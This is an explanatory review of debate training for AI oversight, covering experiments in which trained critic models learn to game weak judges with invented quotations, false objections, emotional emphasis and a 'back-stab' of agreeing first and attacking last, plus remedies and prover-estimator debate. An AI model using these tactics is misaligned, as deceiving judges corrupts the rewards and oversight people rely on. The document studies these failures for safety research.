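The concurrent project on MATH used Qwen3-30B-A3B for both debaters and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, as the judge. The researchers kept only problems from the two hardest of the dataset's five difficulty levels. They trained with two versions of debate. In the two-turn version, the proposer writes a solution and the critic responds. The four-turn version adds a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. For comparison, they also trained one proposer that faced the judge without a critic (consultancy) and another that was rewarded for matching the answer key (RLVR).

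Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate scored between consultancy and RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. When they repeated the runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the four methods gave similar results, which makes sense because this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training.

In the four-turn runs, however, the judge got worse while the proposer got better. The Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more gradually.

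### Harsh critiques and sudden reversals

The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. A typical critique repeated several times that the solution was incomplete and was not a full proof.

The complaint that a solution isn't a complete proof is hard to answer because it is often true. Most MATH problems ask for a number or an expression, and a good solution usually doesn't include a full proof. The researchers measured whether the final answer was correct but asked the judge to assess the solution's quality, and the critic exploited the difference. They suspect the judge's instructions, which offered three possible verdicts, may be partly to blame. The judge in the Google DeepMind runs had clearer instructions, which said that only the final answer counts.

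In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to hide its attack, which the researchers call the back-stab strategy. In its first speech, the critic agreed that the solution appeared correct, so the proposer had nothing to rebut. It then declared the solution wrong in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The accuracy results are weak evidence for debate. They come from a single random seed, although the researchers say their other experiments looked similar. The researchers hoped for a positive result and spent more time improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which may be one reason consultancy did worst. They also put little work into the Llama judge, so better instructions might have made it harder to fool. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth, and nobody tested its effect. The researchers don't claim that debate beat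 the other methods. They published the results as a progress update, and no fuller paper appears to have followed.

The evidence about the critic is stronger because the critic learned the same tactics against both judges, and Google DeepMind's critics learned similar ones on different problems.

### What Google DeepMind's critics learned

Kenton and colleagues found that under the ordinary judge, the critic settled on two main strategies. It pointed out steps the proposer really had skipped or claims the proposer hadn't justified, and these critiques convinced the judge. It also raised quibbles about the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. These sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

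In one published debate from 60% of the way through training, the task was to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x form a geometric sequence. The proposer wrote y for log₂ x, which turns the three terms into y, 1 + y/2 and (2 + y)/3. In a geometric sequence, the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two. This gives y² − 4y − 12 = 0, so y is 6 or −2 and x is 64 or 1/4. The proposer checked y = 0 separately and ruled it out because the terms would be 0, 1 and 2/3.

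The critic called this separate check contradictory and claimed that the proposer hadn't shown 64 and 1/4 to be the only solutions, although a quadratic equation has at most two roots. The judge checked the algebra, concluded that the critic had misunderstood the argument, and accepted the answer. The critic missed a better quibble, which is that the terms are −2, 0 and 0 when x is 1/4, and some definitions don't allow a geometric sequence to have a common ratio of zero.

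Critics behaved much worse when the judge couldn't reason before giving its verdict. They routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and they used bold text and capitals for emphasis. Almost all their valid objections were about mistakes in copying a number or expression. The judge was easily swayed. In their post on the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe critics demanding that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

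### Why false objections pay

The critic's reward is the share of votes against the solution, whether or not the solution is correct. If the solution is correct and the critic honestly says so, all eight votes will probably go to the proposer and the critic will get nothing. The critic risks nothing by inventing a flaw instead, because it also gets nothing if the judge sees through it, and each vote it wins this way adds 0.125 to its reward.

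Averaging the votes discourages bluffing when an honest argument would win some votes, but here an honest critic wins none. Averaging also encourages quibbles, because a quibble that wins one vote in eight still earns a small reward. If the majority side took the whole reward, quibbles would rarely earn anything.

An honest critic can also get less reward as the proposer improves. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model in the MATH project could already solve most of the problems before training, which may be why the critic relied so heavily on false objections.

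Prompts do little to stop critics from learning to exploit the judge, as Google DeepMind found with its "Honest Broker" critic. The MATH project's researchers think prompts and starting weights determine where training begins, while the turn order and the judge's criteria determine where it leads. They expect the starting point to matter less as training gets longer, so they are more interested in changing the turn order and the criteria.

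### The advantage of speaking last

The critic has an advantage before anyone judges its arguments, because it reads the finished solution and can choose the best line of attack. The proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues consider this partly good because it forces the proposer to be very convincing.

Letting the critic have the last word is harder to defend. In both versions of the MATH project's debate, nobody answered the critic's final speech. The four-turn version included a rebuttal, but the critic spoke again after it. Google DeepMind's three-turn version gave the proposer the last word, and the weakened judge's verdicts held up better than in debates that ended with the critique.

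This suggests that speaking last matters, but the rebuttal also gave the judge more to read and a second look at the mathematics. Neither project compared three-turn with four-turn debates, which would show how much harm the critic's final speech does.

### What word limits do

In preliminary runs without word limits, Google DeepMind's critics wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, while proposer accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critics' wins to the judge's verbosity bias, its tendency to give longer arguments too much credit.

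The earlier formula for the proposer's incentive helps explain this. A proposer gains a − b by being correct, where a is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers and b is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This gain can't exceed a, so if the critic wins nearly every debate, a is close to zero and the proposer has almost no reason to be right. That would explain why accuracy stopped rising. For accuracy to fall, the few votes the proposer still won probably had to depend on something other than correctness.

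The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The prompt states the limit, and a script subtracts reward in proportion to the excess. The researchers don't publish the rate, but at 0.002 per word, for example, a critique 100 words over the limit would lose 0.2, so the extra words would increase its reward only if they won at least two more of the eight votes. The limit doesn't apply to private reasoning, so the critic can reason at length to find an error but has only a few sentences to explain it.

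The word limits kept proposer accuracy stable, but they didn't make the critic honest. With a 150-word limit, it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. It isn't clear how much further the limit could rise before accuracy suffered. The MATH project's critics could write 768 tokens per speech, or well over 500 words, and they had two speeches in the four-turn version. This may be another reason the judge's verdicts got worse there.

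With a short word limit, a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error. In the earlier debate about the smallest value of an expression, the critic had 100 words. It wrote that the proposer's value left a cubic equation with only one real root, when the problem needed three positive ones, but it gave no reason. The judge worked out the reason itself. At that value, the equation could have three real roots only if they were all equal. Their product is 1, so each would have to be 1 and their sum would be 3, but the proposer's sum was about 3.62.

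The critic could have fitted that explanation within the limit if it hadn't used some of its words to say twice that the answer was wrong. But the weakened judge was very unlikely to work out the missing explanation itself. Some flaws also take more words to explain, such as an error in a large program that appears only when several parts interact. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may keep out substantive critiques and so let subtle mistakes through. They would prefer a protocol or a stronger judge that makes longer critiques safe. For now, they expect judge hacking to be the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

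### Other remedies

Word limits are one of several ways to restrain the critic, and researchers have tried only some of the others in training.

| Remedy | Tried in debate training? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the proposer the last word | Yes, by Kenton and colleagues | Helped the weakened judge but not the ordinary one |
| Allow draws | Yes, in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues | Similar to training without a critic, or worse |
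| Use a stronger judge | Yes, in the MATH project | The judge's verdicts got worse more slowly |
| Warn the judge about the critic | Yes, by Kenton and colleagues | Unknown, because they report no runs without the warning |
| Penalize unfounded critiques | No | |
| Have both sides make closing statements at the same time | No | |
| Check the critic's quotations with a script | Not in either project | |

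Google DeepMind warned its judge to assess critiques carefully, because the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. In three-turn debates, it also told the judge to ignore who spoke last. The weakened judge still accepted invented quotations, so a warning is not enough for a judge that can't check what it reads.

The MATH project's researchers suggest a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique is unfounded. This would at least make bluffing risky. But without an answer key, the same judge that accepted the critique would probably have to decide whether it was unfounded.

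A penalty could also discourage honest critics from reporting real flaws. Suppose a critic finds a real but subtle flaw, and its critique wins three of eight votes on average. If the judge mistakenly calls the critique unfounded 80% of the time and the penalty is 0.5, the critic's average reward is 0.375 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.025. The critic would get a higher reward, zero, by agreeing with the wrong answer.

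The same researchers propose simultaneous closing statements so that the critic no longer has the last word. This may not prevent the back-stab strategy, because the critic could still agree at first and attack in its closing statement, and the proposer would have to write its own without seeing the attack. A better rule might hold the critic to its opening position, as the 2018 proposal held debaters to their first answers.

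Invented quotations should be the easiest problem to fix. In QuALITY debates, a script already checks whether quoted words appear in the story. A similar script could compare the critic's quotations with the proposer's solution and mark the false ones for the judge. But it wouldn't catch false claims about what a quoted step means, and the critic might learn to make those instead.

The MATH project's researchers don't know whether fixing one tactic at a time will produce a robust protocol or a series of subtler failures. Carro and colleagues tested juries as a remedy for judge hacking, but their debaters hadn't trained against a jury, so the test doesn't show whether debaters could learn to exploit one. Carro and colleagues still describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

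### Training the critic on the right answers

Perhaps critics bluff because they can't tell which solutions are wrong. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key under two rewards, while a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions.

In one test, the critic classified each solution as correct or incorrect and earned reward when it was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on held-out problems, so the model can recognize many wrong answers.

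In the other test, the critic earned reward when the usual frozen judge reached the right verdict. It had to support correct solutions and refute wrong ones, so bluffing no longer helped. Its reward rose only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its initial verdict. They didn't analyze the transcripts, so they can't say which. The judge may also have been right about most solutions already, leaving few verdicts for a truthful critic to correct.

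Bluffing may therefore arise because a critic can classify an answer correctly and still be unable to convince the judge. This fits what Elasky and colleagues found with untrained debaters. It wasn't enough for the critic to classify answers better than the judge. The judge also had to check the critic's position instead of summarizing it as if it were testimony, and a better critic can do little to make that happen.

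*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the study, reports that debate failed when Qwen3-4B judged code and mathematics and when gpt-oss-20B judged code. These judges tended to summarize arguments without verifying them, and they made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to verify something. A judge like this gives a critic little reason to be accurate, because a confident false objection looks much the same as a true one in a summary.

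The answer-key tests don't show that persuading a judge of the truth is harder than misleading it, though Kenton and colleagues lean toward that view. They warn that the critic's rewards in these tests aren't comparable with each other or with those in the main runs, because the tasks and opponents differ. A fairer test would train one critic to lead the judge to right verdicts and another to lead it to wrong ones, using the same judge and solutions for both, and compare how quickly each improved.

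### Whether the critic's honesty matters

In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible for the client, guilty or not. On this view, the critic's lies don't matter as long as the proposer improves.

Two results provide some evidence for this view. The MATH project's proposer kept improving even when the judge was likely to reject its solutions, which is possible as long as a − b stays positive. Google DeepMind's proposer became about as accurate against a critic told to mislead the judge as against an ordinary one.

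Kenton and colleagues wanted their critics to search persistently for real flaws, and were disappointed that the critics also made many superficial attempts to impress the judge. The comparison with a lawyer is limited too, because a critic that makes up quotations earns reward whenever the judge accepts them, whereas a lawyer who did so would face punishment.

On the other hand, bad verdicts could eventually make the proposer worse, as happened in the runs without word limits. This could also happen more gradually. If the critic always complains that a solution isn't a complete proof, the proposer will learn to write solutions that look like complete proofs. Some of that effort may improve the mathematics, but some may go into making wrong answers look rigorous. The MATH runs may have been too short to show this.

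Developers would at least have some warning that a critic is fooling the judge, because the proposer's reward would fall. This is harder to miss than a proposer fooling the judge, which raises the proposer's reward and makes training appear to be going well. The MATH project's researchers also suggest including some questions with known answers in training, so that developers can see when the judge's verdicts are getting worse.

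The critic's behavior is harder to dismiss when it shares weights with the proposer, as it did in the Google DeepMind runs. Developers can discard the critic's speeches after training, but they keep the model that learned to invent quotations. Like the coding agent that tampers with its tests, a model rewarded for lying to a judge could become dishonest more generally, even if during training it lies only when prompted to play the critic. Using separate weights for the critic would avoid this but take about twice the memory. To see whether that is worthwhile, researchers could train proposers both ways and compare their honesty on unrelated tasks.

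## Whether the critic needs training

Training the critic takes a lot of compute, and in both the Google DeepMind and MATH projects it taught the critic to bluff. A developer could instead train only the proposer and prompt an ordinary, frozen model to attack each answer. If the proposer improved as much as it does with a trained critic, debate's benefit would come from showing the judge an objection, and self-play would be unnecessary.

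### Best-of-N as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so researchers often imitate them with best-of-N, in which a model writes N outputs and a script keeps the one the judge scores highest. This favors the same outputs as training would, but doesn't change the model's weights.

Khan and colleagues used the method in 2024 to make debaters more persuasive on QuALITY. They used a placeholder for the opponent's speech and kept the version of each debater's speech that did best with the judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. However, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael points out that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it was unusually easy to exploit.

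*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later provided a rough check on best-of-N as a substitute for training. With trained models and a better-calibrated judge, stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate, but stronger consultants made no clear difference. Best-of-N therefore predicted the results of training better for debate than for consultancy.

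Both experiments assigned the answers. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment extended best-of-N to debates in which the proposer writes its own answer and each player can be optimized separately. For each question, the method works like this:

1. The proposer writes 50 answers.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each answer. If the protocol includes rebuttals, the proposer writes 20 replies to each critique.
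3. The judge reads every branch of this tree and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the proposer's answer is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
4. A script starts with the last speech. It gives more weight to rebuttals with higher scores, and the weighted average becomes the value of the critique they respond to.
5. The script then gives more weight to critiques with lower values, because the critic wants the judge to reject the answer. The weighted average becomes the value of the answer.
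6. Finally, the script gives more weight to answers with higher values. The combined weight of the correct answers is the proposer's accuracy.

The weights come from a formula. Rank the N answers from 1 (lowest value) to N (highest). Best-of-n draws n of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest rank. The probability that it keeps the answer with rank r is:

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

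The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. With 50 answers, each has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1, but the top answer has an 18% chance when n is 10. The critic's formula is the same, with the ranking reversed and m draws instead of n. Researchers can therefore change how strongly they optimize either player without generating new text.

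### A tree with two answers

In an invented example, the proposer writes one correct answer and one wrong answer that reads better, and the critic writes two critiques of each.

| | Judge's score with no critique | With first critique | With second critique | Value when m = 1 | Value when m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

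When m is 1, the critic isn't optimized, and an answer's value is the plain average of its two scores. When m is 2, the harsher critique has a weight of 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4 and the milder one 1/4. The correct answer's value is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.65.

If the proposer uses best-of-2, it picks the answer with the higher value three quarters of the time. Without a critic, the wrong answer scores higher, so the proposer is right only 25% of the time, compared with 50% if it picked at random. With a critic, it is right 75% of the time. Optimizing the critic lowers both values but doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays at 75%.

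A stronger critic helps only if it changes which answer has the higher value. If the judge's scores for the wrong answer had been 0.95 and 0.50, that answer's value with the ordinary critic would have been 0.73, above the correct answer's 0.70. With the optimized critic, it would have been 0.61, below the correct answer's 0.65, and proposer accuracy would have risen from 25% to 75%.

### Adding a critic helped, but optimizing it didn't

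Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge. It also tried GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and two other open-weight models as judges. It told the critic in the prompt it was "forbidden from conceding", and gave the proposer the same instruction for its rebuttals.

| | Optimizing the proposer against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal as well |
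|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Accuracy fell while the win rate rose | Less judge hacking, higher accuracy | Accuracy rose further |
| ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Higher accuracy | Accuracy rose further |
| miniF2F (formal proofs) | Signs of judge hacking | Less judge hacking, higher accuracy | Accuracy fell while the win rate rose |

A debate contains more tokens than a single answer, and a proposer might do better if it could use the extra tokens to think. To test this, the researchers gave a lone proposer a thinking budget as large as the longest debate. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs.

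The rebuttals may have failed on formal proofs because the judge couldn't check them. A proof in Lean often cites theorems from a large library, and whether it works depends on their exact names and conditions. If the critic says a theorem doesn't exist and the proposer says it does, a judge that must answer in one word can rely on little except its memory.

Optimizing the critic or the rebuttals made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three tasks. Results were similar with the other debaters and judges. They were also similar on LiveCodeBench when the judge could reason before giving its verdict and eight sampled verdicts replaced the single score.

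### What the stronger critiques contained

The overall result does not show how much the questions differed. Optimizing the critic raised accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. On these five, the best critiques included a specific input on which the program failed. In the weaker critiques, the critic looked for such an input but did not find one.

In one question, the task is to find the average number of random moves it takes to visit every point of a tree with N arms, each M points long, starting from the center. The proposer's program used a guessed formula, NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the right answer, 20, for the example in the problem. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, found that the formula matched its own figures each time, and still insisted that the formula must fail somewhere. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger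 critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4, and the judge's score dropped to zero.

Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The first move reaches one arm and the second returns to the center. From there it takes three more moves on average to reach the other arm, because each attempt has a 50% chance of going the right way and a failed attempt uses two moves. The critic had found an input on which the program fails, but its arithmetic was also wrong, and the judge accepted the wrong answer. The same critique might have worked against a correct program, since best-of-N selects whichever critique lowers the judge's score most, and a confidently stated wrong number can lower it.

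On another question, optimizing the critic reduced accuracy. The program used an unreliable search method, but even the best critique included no input that made the program fail. It contained two worked examples, an acknowledgment that the search succeeded on both, and an assertion that other values could break it. When no critique of a wrong answer contains real evidence, selecting the harshest ones mostly adds noise.

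A small benefit could also go unnoticed because the estimates are noisy. With 50 critiques and m = 10, the five harshest receive about 65% of the weight, so an answer's value depends on very few samples. A small m gives more stable estimates but hardly changes the order of the answers. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, optimizing the critic seemed to help slightly once the proposer was also strongly optimized, but Arcadia Alignment couldn't distinguish this from chance.

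A follow-up analysis in the comments on the study separates two uses of extra critiques. A script can average the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which gives a more reliable estimate of how well an answer withstands criticism. It can also search for the harshest critique. Averaging had a large effect, while searching had almost none except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

The unoptimized critic in these experiments was better than a single prompted critique because each answer's value was averaged over 50 critiques. In ordinary debate training, a solution usually faces only one. The noise from a single critique would partly average out over many updates, but learning would be slower. A developer with a frozen critic could instead sample several critiques of each solution, which would require more calls to the critic and the judge.

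### Evidence that training matters

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion, that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. When they trained the proposer against frozen critics in preliminary runs, it did about as well as with no critic, or worse.

That conclusion is too strong for the paper's evidence. The paper mentions the result in one sentence, which also covers the runs with draws, and gives no figures. It describes the critics only as models used through an API, so it isn't clear how capable they were or how they were prompted. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because it comes from the only comparison of the two that involved real debate training with a weak judge.

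*RLAC* (2025) reports that trained critics are more effective than fixed ones in a related game. A generator writes a text or a program, and a critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input that will break the code. An outside tool checks that point. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. During training on eight-sentence biographies, Qwen3-8B's average number of incorrect facts fell from about 12 to 3. The method slightly outperformed one that checked every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks.

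A critic in this game can't win with a false objection, because the tool checks each claim by consulting Wikipedia or running the program. Training therefore makes the critic better at finding real errors. In debate, training also rewards false objections that fool the judge. *RLAC* suggests that a trained critic is worth having when something reliable checks its claims, but a weak judge may not be reliable enough.

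### Why the results might differ

Arcadia Alignment applied much less optimization than a training run does. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was before. If 1% of a model's solutions contain a fake verdict from the judge, and the judge always prefers them, best-of-20 would choose one about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). In Google DeepMind's baseline, training eventually put comments of this kind in almost every solution.

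A frozen critic may be good enough at first, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that training it might become useful only once the proposer starts to exploit what it misses. In some of Arcadia Alignment's experiments with a critic, accuracy was starting to fall at the highest levels of optimization. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any such source.

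Best-of-N also selects answers to each question separately, so a trick that fools the judge on one question has no effect on which answers it selects for the next. In training, the proposer can learn a trick on a few questions and then use it on all of them. A trained critic could learn to expose the trick just as widely, but it could also learn one all-purpose bluff. Best-of-N would capture neither effect, so it could understate or overstate the benefit of training the critic.

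Another difference is that Google DeepMind's trained critics could reason privately before writing, while Arcadia Alignment's critics couldn't. Choosing the best of ten critiques written without that reasoning is a poor approximation of training a critic to search for an error before explaining it.

Finally, one or both results could be wrong. Arcadia Alignment's 28 questions may have been too few or too easy to show a benefit, and Google DeepMind's runs were preliminary. A better test would train the proposer with no critic, with a frozen critic and with a critic that trains alongside it, using the same learning rate and several runs of each. It could also include a critic that is trained first and then frozen. If that critic did as well as one that kept training, the critic would need skill but wouldn't need to keep adapting to the proposer.

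### When an untrained critic helps

A frozen critic is useful only if its critiques help the judge. Elasky and colleagues studied when this happens with untrained models. The next table compares a judge that reads only the proposer's answer, as in plain RLAIF, with one that also reads the critic's opening speech. The macro-F1 figures come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the post on the study. The checking rates are the share of correct verdicts in which an AI review of the transcripts found that the judge had worked something out for itself.

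| Debater and judge | Macro-F1, answer only | Macro-F1, with critique | Judge checks, answer only | Judge checks, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 0.661 | 0.846 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.719 | 0.896 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.621 | 0.761 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 0.789 | 0.773 | 67% | 16% |
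| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 0.729 | 0.752 | 61% | 25% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers as correct or incorrect, and the critique made the judge about as accurate as the critic. In the last two, the critic had almost no advantage. Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this wasn't enough to give the critic an advantage over the judge.

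The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking answers once it had a critique to read, yet its macro-F1 hardly changed. It seems to have adopted the critic's judgments, which were about as accurate as its own. This does little harm when the critic is meant to be accurate, but in debate training a judge that defers to the critic would reward false objections too.

Even judges that do check can adopt a critic's mistakes. In the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many answers it labeled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop must come from question difficulty, since critics tend to get harder questions wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge often just approves the critic's view.

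The post later added mathematics problems and now lists five of eight pairings as successes for debate. In one of these, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat only consultancy, where the proposer goes on to defend its answer. Macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when the judge read the answer alone. Plain RLAIF has no defense speech, so the right baseline for training is the answer alone, and this pairing shows no benefit over it. Against that baseline, debate clearly helped in four of the eight pairings.

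Because macro-F1 can favor judges that use both verdicts equally, the researchers also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. In the table's first three pairings, it was 13 to 14 points higher with debate than with consultancy. In the earlier notation, balanced accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so the proposer's gain from being correct, a − b, was 26 to 29 points higher. That is much more than expected from the fall of 7.3 to 10 points in wrongly accepted answers, probably because that fall is measured as a share of all answers, including correct ones.

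Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals rarely changed the outcome. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on code and puzzles, perhaps because its critic had to attack every answer, even correct ones, which then needed a defense. A critic that is free to agree often leaves nothing to rebut.

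That freedom also limits what we can learn from the study about training. One commenter on the post called the setup "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. When these critics were wrong, they had usually accepted a bad answer, especially on the puzzles. A critic rewarded for rejections would tend to reject good answers instead.

### A test before training

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before using debate to label rewards. A developer would need a sample of questions that resemble the training tasks and have known answers. The proposer answers them, the judge grades the answers alone, and the critic model separately classifies each one as correct or incorrect. The judge then grades the answers again with a critique, and the developer reads some of the judge's verdicts to see whether the judge still checks the work.

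If the critic is no better than the judge, its critiques will probably add little at the start of training. If the critic is better but the judge stops checking the critiques, a different judge or a clearer prompt may help. Developers could also show the judge deliberately false objections to correct answers, because training will reward any that persuade it. If a protocol passes, they could then run a best-of-N test to see what happens when both players start trying to win.

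Training could still work if a model fails the test. Google DeepMind's policy started slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems, so it may not have been better at classifying answers either. It might have failed the test before training, yet debate training improved its accuracy.

This could also explain why Google DeepMind's frozen critics didn't help. If those critics were only about as good as the untrained policy, their critiques may have given the judge little useful information, and they couldn't improve. Arcadia Alignment's prompted critic was Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than its judges. A developer whose critic is much stronger than the judge may be able to leave it frozen, at least for a short run. In a long run, the proposer would have more time to learn what the critic misses.

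## Training protocols that break arguments into parts

In the experiments so far, the judge could read the whole solution, and a critic could usually state its objection in a few sentences. A research project or a large program is too long for that. If a critic claims that one function in such a program returns the wrong value, the judge may have to understand a lot of code to tell whether the critic is right.

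In recursive debate, the debaters dispute smaller and smaller parts of an argument. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the proposer answers the critic by tracing a function step by step. The critic picks one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library behaves differently. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program runs on a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

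The prime-counting debate from the 2018 proposal worked the same way, halving the range until one number was left. But in that example the critic knew the true counts, so it always knew which half to attack.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which recursive debate can fail because the critic knows that an argument is wrong but doesn't know where. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes that neither debater knows. Both debaters know from a fast calculation, the Miller-Rabin test, that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

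The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten equal ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and the critic has to guess which one to dispute. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten, and so on. After six rounds, the critic has about one chance in a million of having picked the right range every time. It loses almost every debate even though it is right, so training would reward the false answer.

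Here the judge could run the Miller-Rabin test too, but most questions have no such shortcut. The problem also came up in Barnes's experiments with human debaters. The judge could reject any argument that might hide a flaw in this way, but it would then reject many honest arguments too.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* offered an earlier remedy, in which the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing even against an opponent that uses far more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. For a program, they would need documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance, which would take much of the work that recursion was supposed to avoid.

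### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different solution in 2025. The proposer, here called the prover, still breaks its claim into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
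2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A script works out what these imply for the claim they came from.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat on it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the prover again says in which direction the estimator is wrong, and the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

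The prover's average reward in each round is:

Reward = weight × direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The old probability is the one the estimator gave the current claim, and the new probability is the one implied by its estimates for the subclaims. In the last round, the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the new probability. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, proportional to the probability the estimator gave the prover's answer. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

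The last round has a weight of 1, and each earlier round has 1/ρ times the weight of the round after it, where ρ limits how fragile the prover's arguments may be.

### A debate about nine studies

In an invented example, the claim is that most of nine studies reliably show that a drug works. Six do and three don't. One round of splitting produces a subclaim for each study, and then the judge checks a single study. With ρ = 3, the weights are 1/9 for the opening reward, 1/3 for the split and 1 for the judge's check.

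| | Opening reward | Split | Judge's check | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, estimator honest | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Claim true, estimator says 10% and stays consistent | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Claim true, estimator says 10% and then tells the truth about the studies | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Claim false, but nobody can find the bad studies | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |

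In the second row, the estimator has to doubt the studies to justify its 10%. The majority disappears only if at least two of the six good studies are unsound, so the estimator assigns a 90% chance that two of them are, though it can't identify which. Each of the six then has a 70% chance of being sound. The prover picks one and says "too low", the judge confirms that the study is sound, and the prover gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

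In the third row, the estimator's figures for the studies imply that the claim is certainly true, which contradicts its earlier estimate of 10%. The prover gains 1/3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.3. The estimator loses more by lying than by being honest, no matter when it stops.

In the last row, two of the prover's six studies are bad, so the claim is false. Both players know that two are bad, but not which two. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0 and each study a probability of 2/3, which is consistent. If the prover picks a study and says "too low", it gains 1/3 two times out of three and loses 2/3 the other time, for an average of zero. The truthful answer would have gained 0.11 against this estimator, so the obfuscated argument is no longer the better choice, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

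All this depends on the prover not knowing more than the estimator. If only the prover knew which two studies were bad, it could earn 2/3 by picking one of them and saying "too high", far more than it would earn for an honest answer. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post explaining the protocol, Irving agrees that the estimator must know what the prover knows. He expects this to hold if the two models are similar and the estimator can see the prover's thoughts or context. Self-play makes the models similar, but in the Google DeepMind runs neither player could see the other's private reasoning.

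### Stability and what the theorem promises

The number ρ comes from a condition called stability. If the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, then:

Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

In the example, ρ is 3, so errors of ten percentage points on every study could change the conclusion at most 30% of the time. With 99 studies, 66 of them sound, ρ would still be only about 4. But ρ is 9 for an argument with nine steps that must all be right, because a small doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

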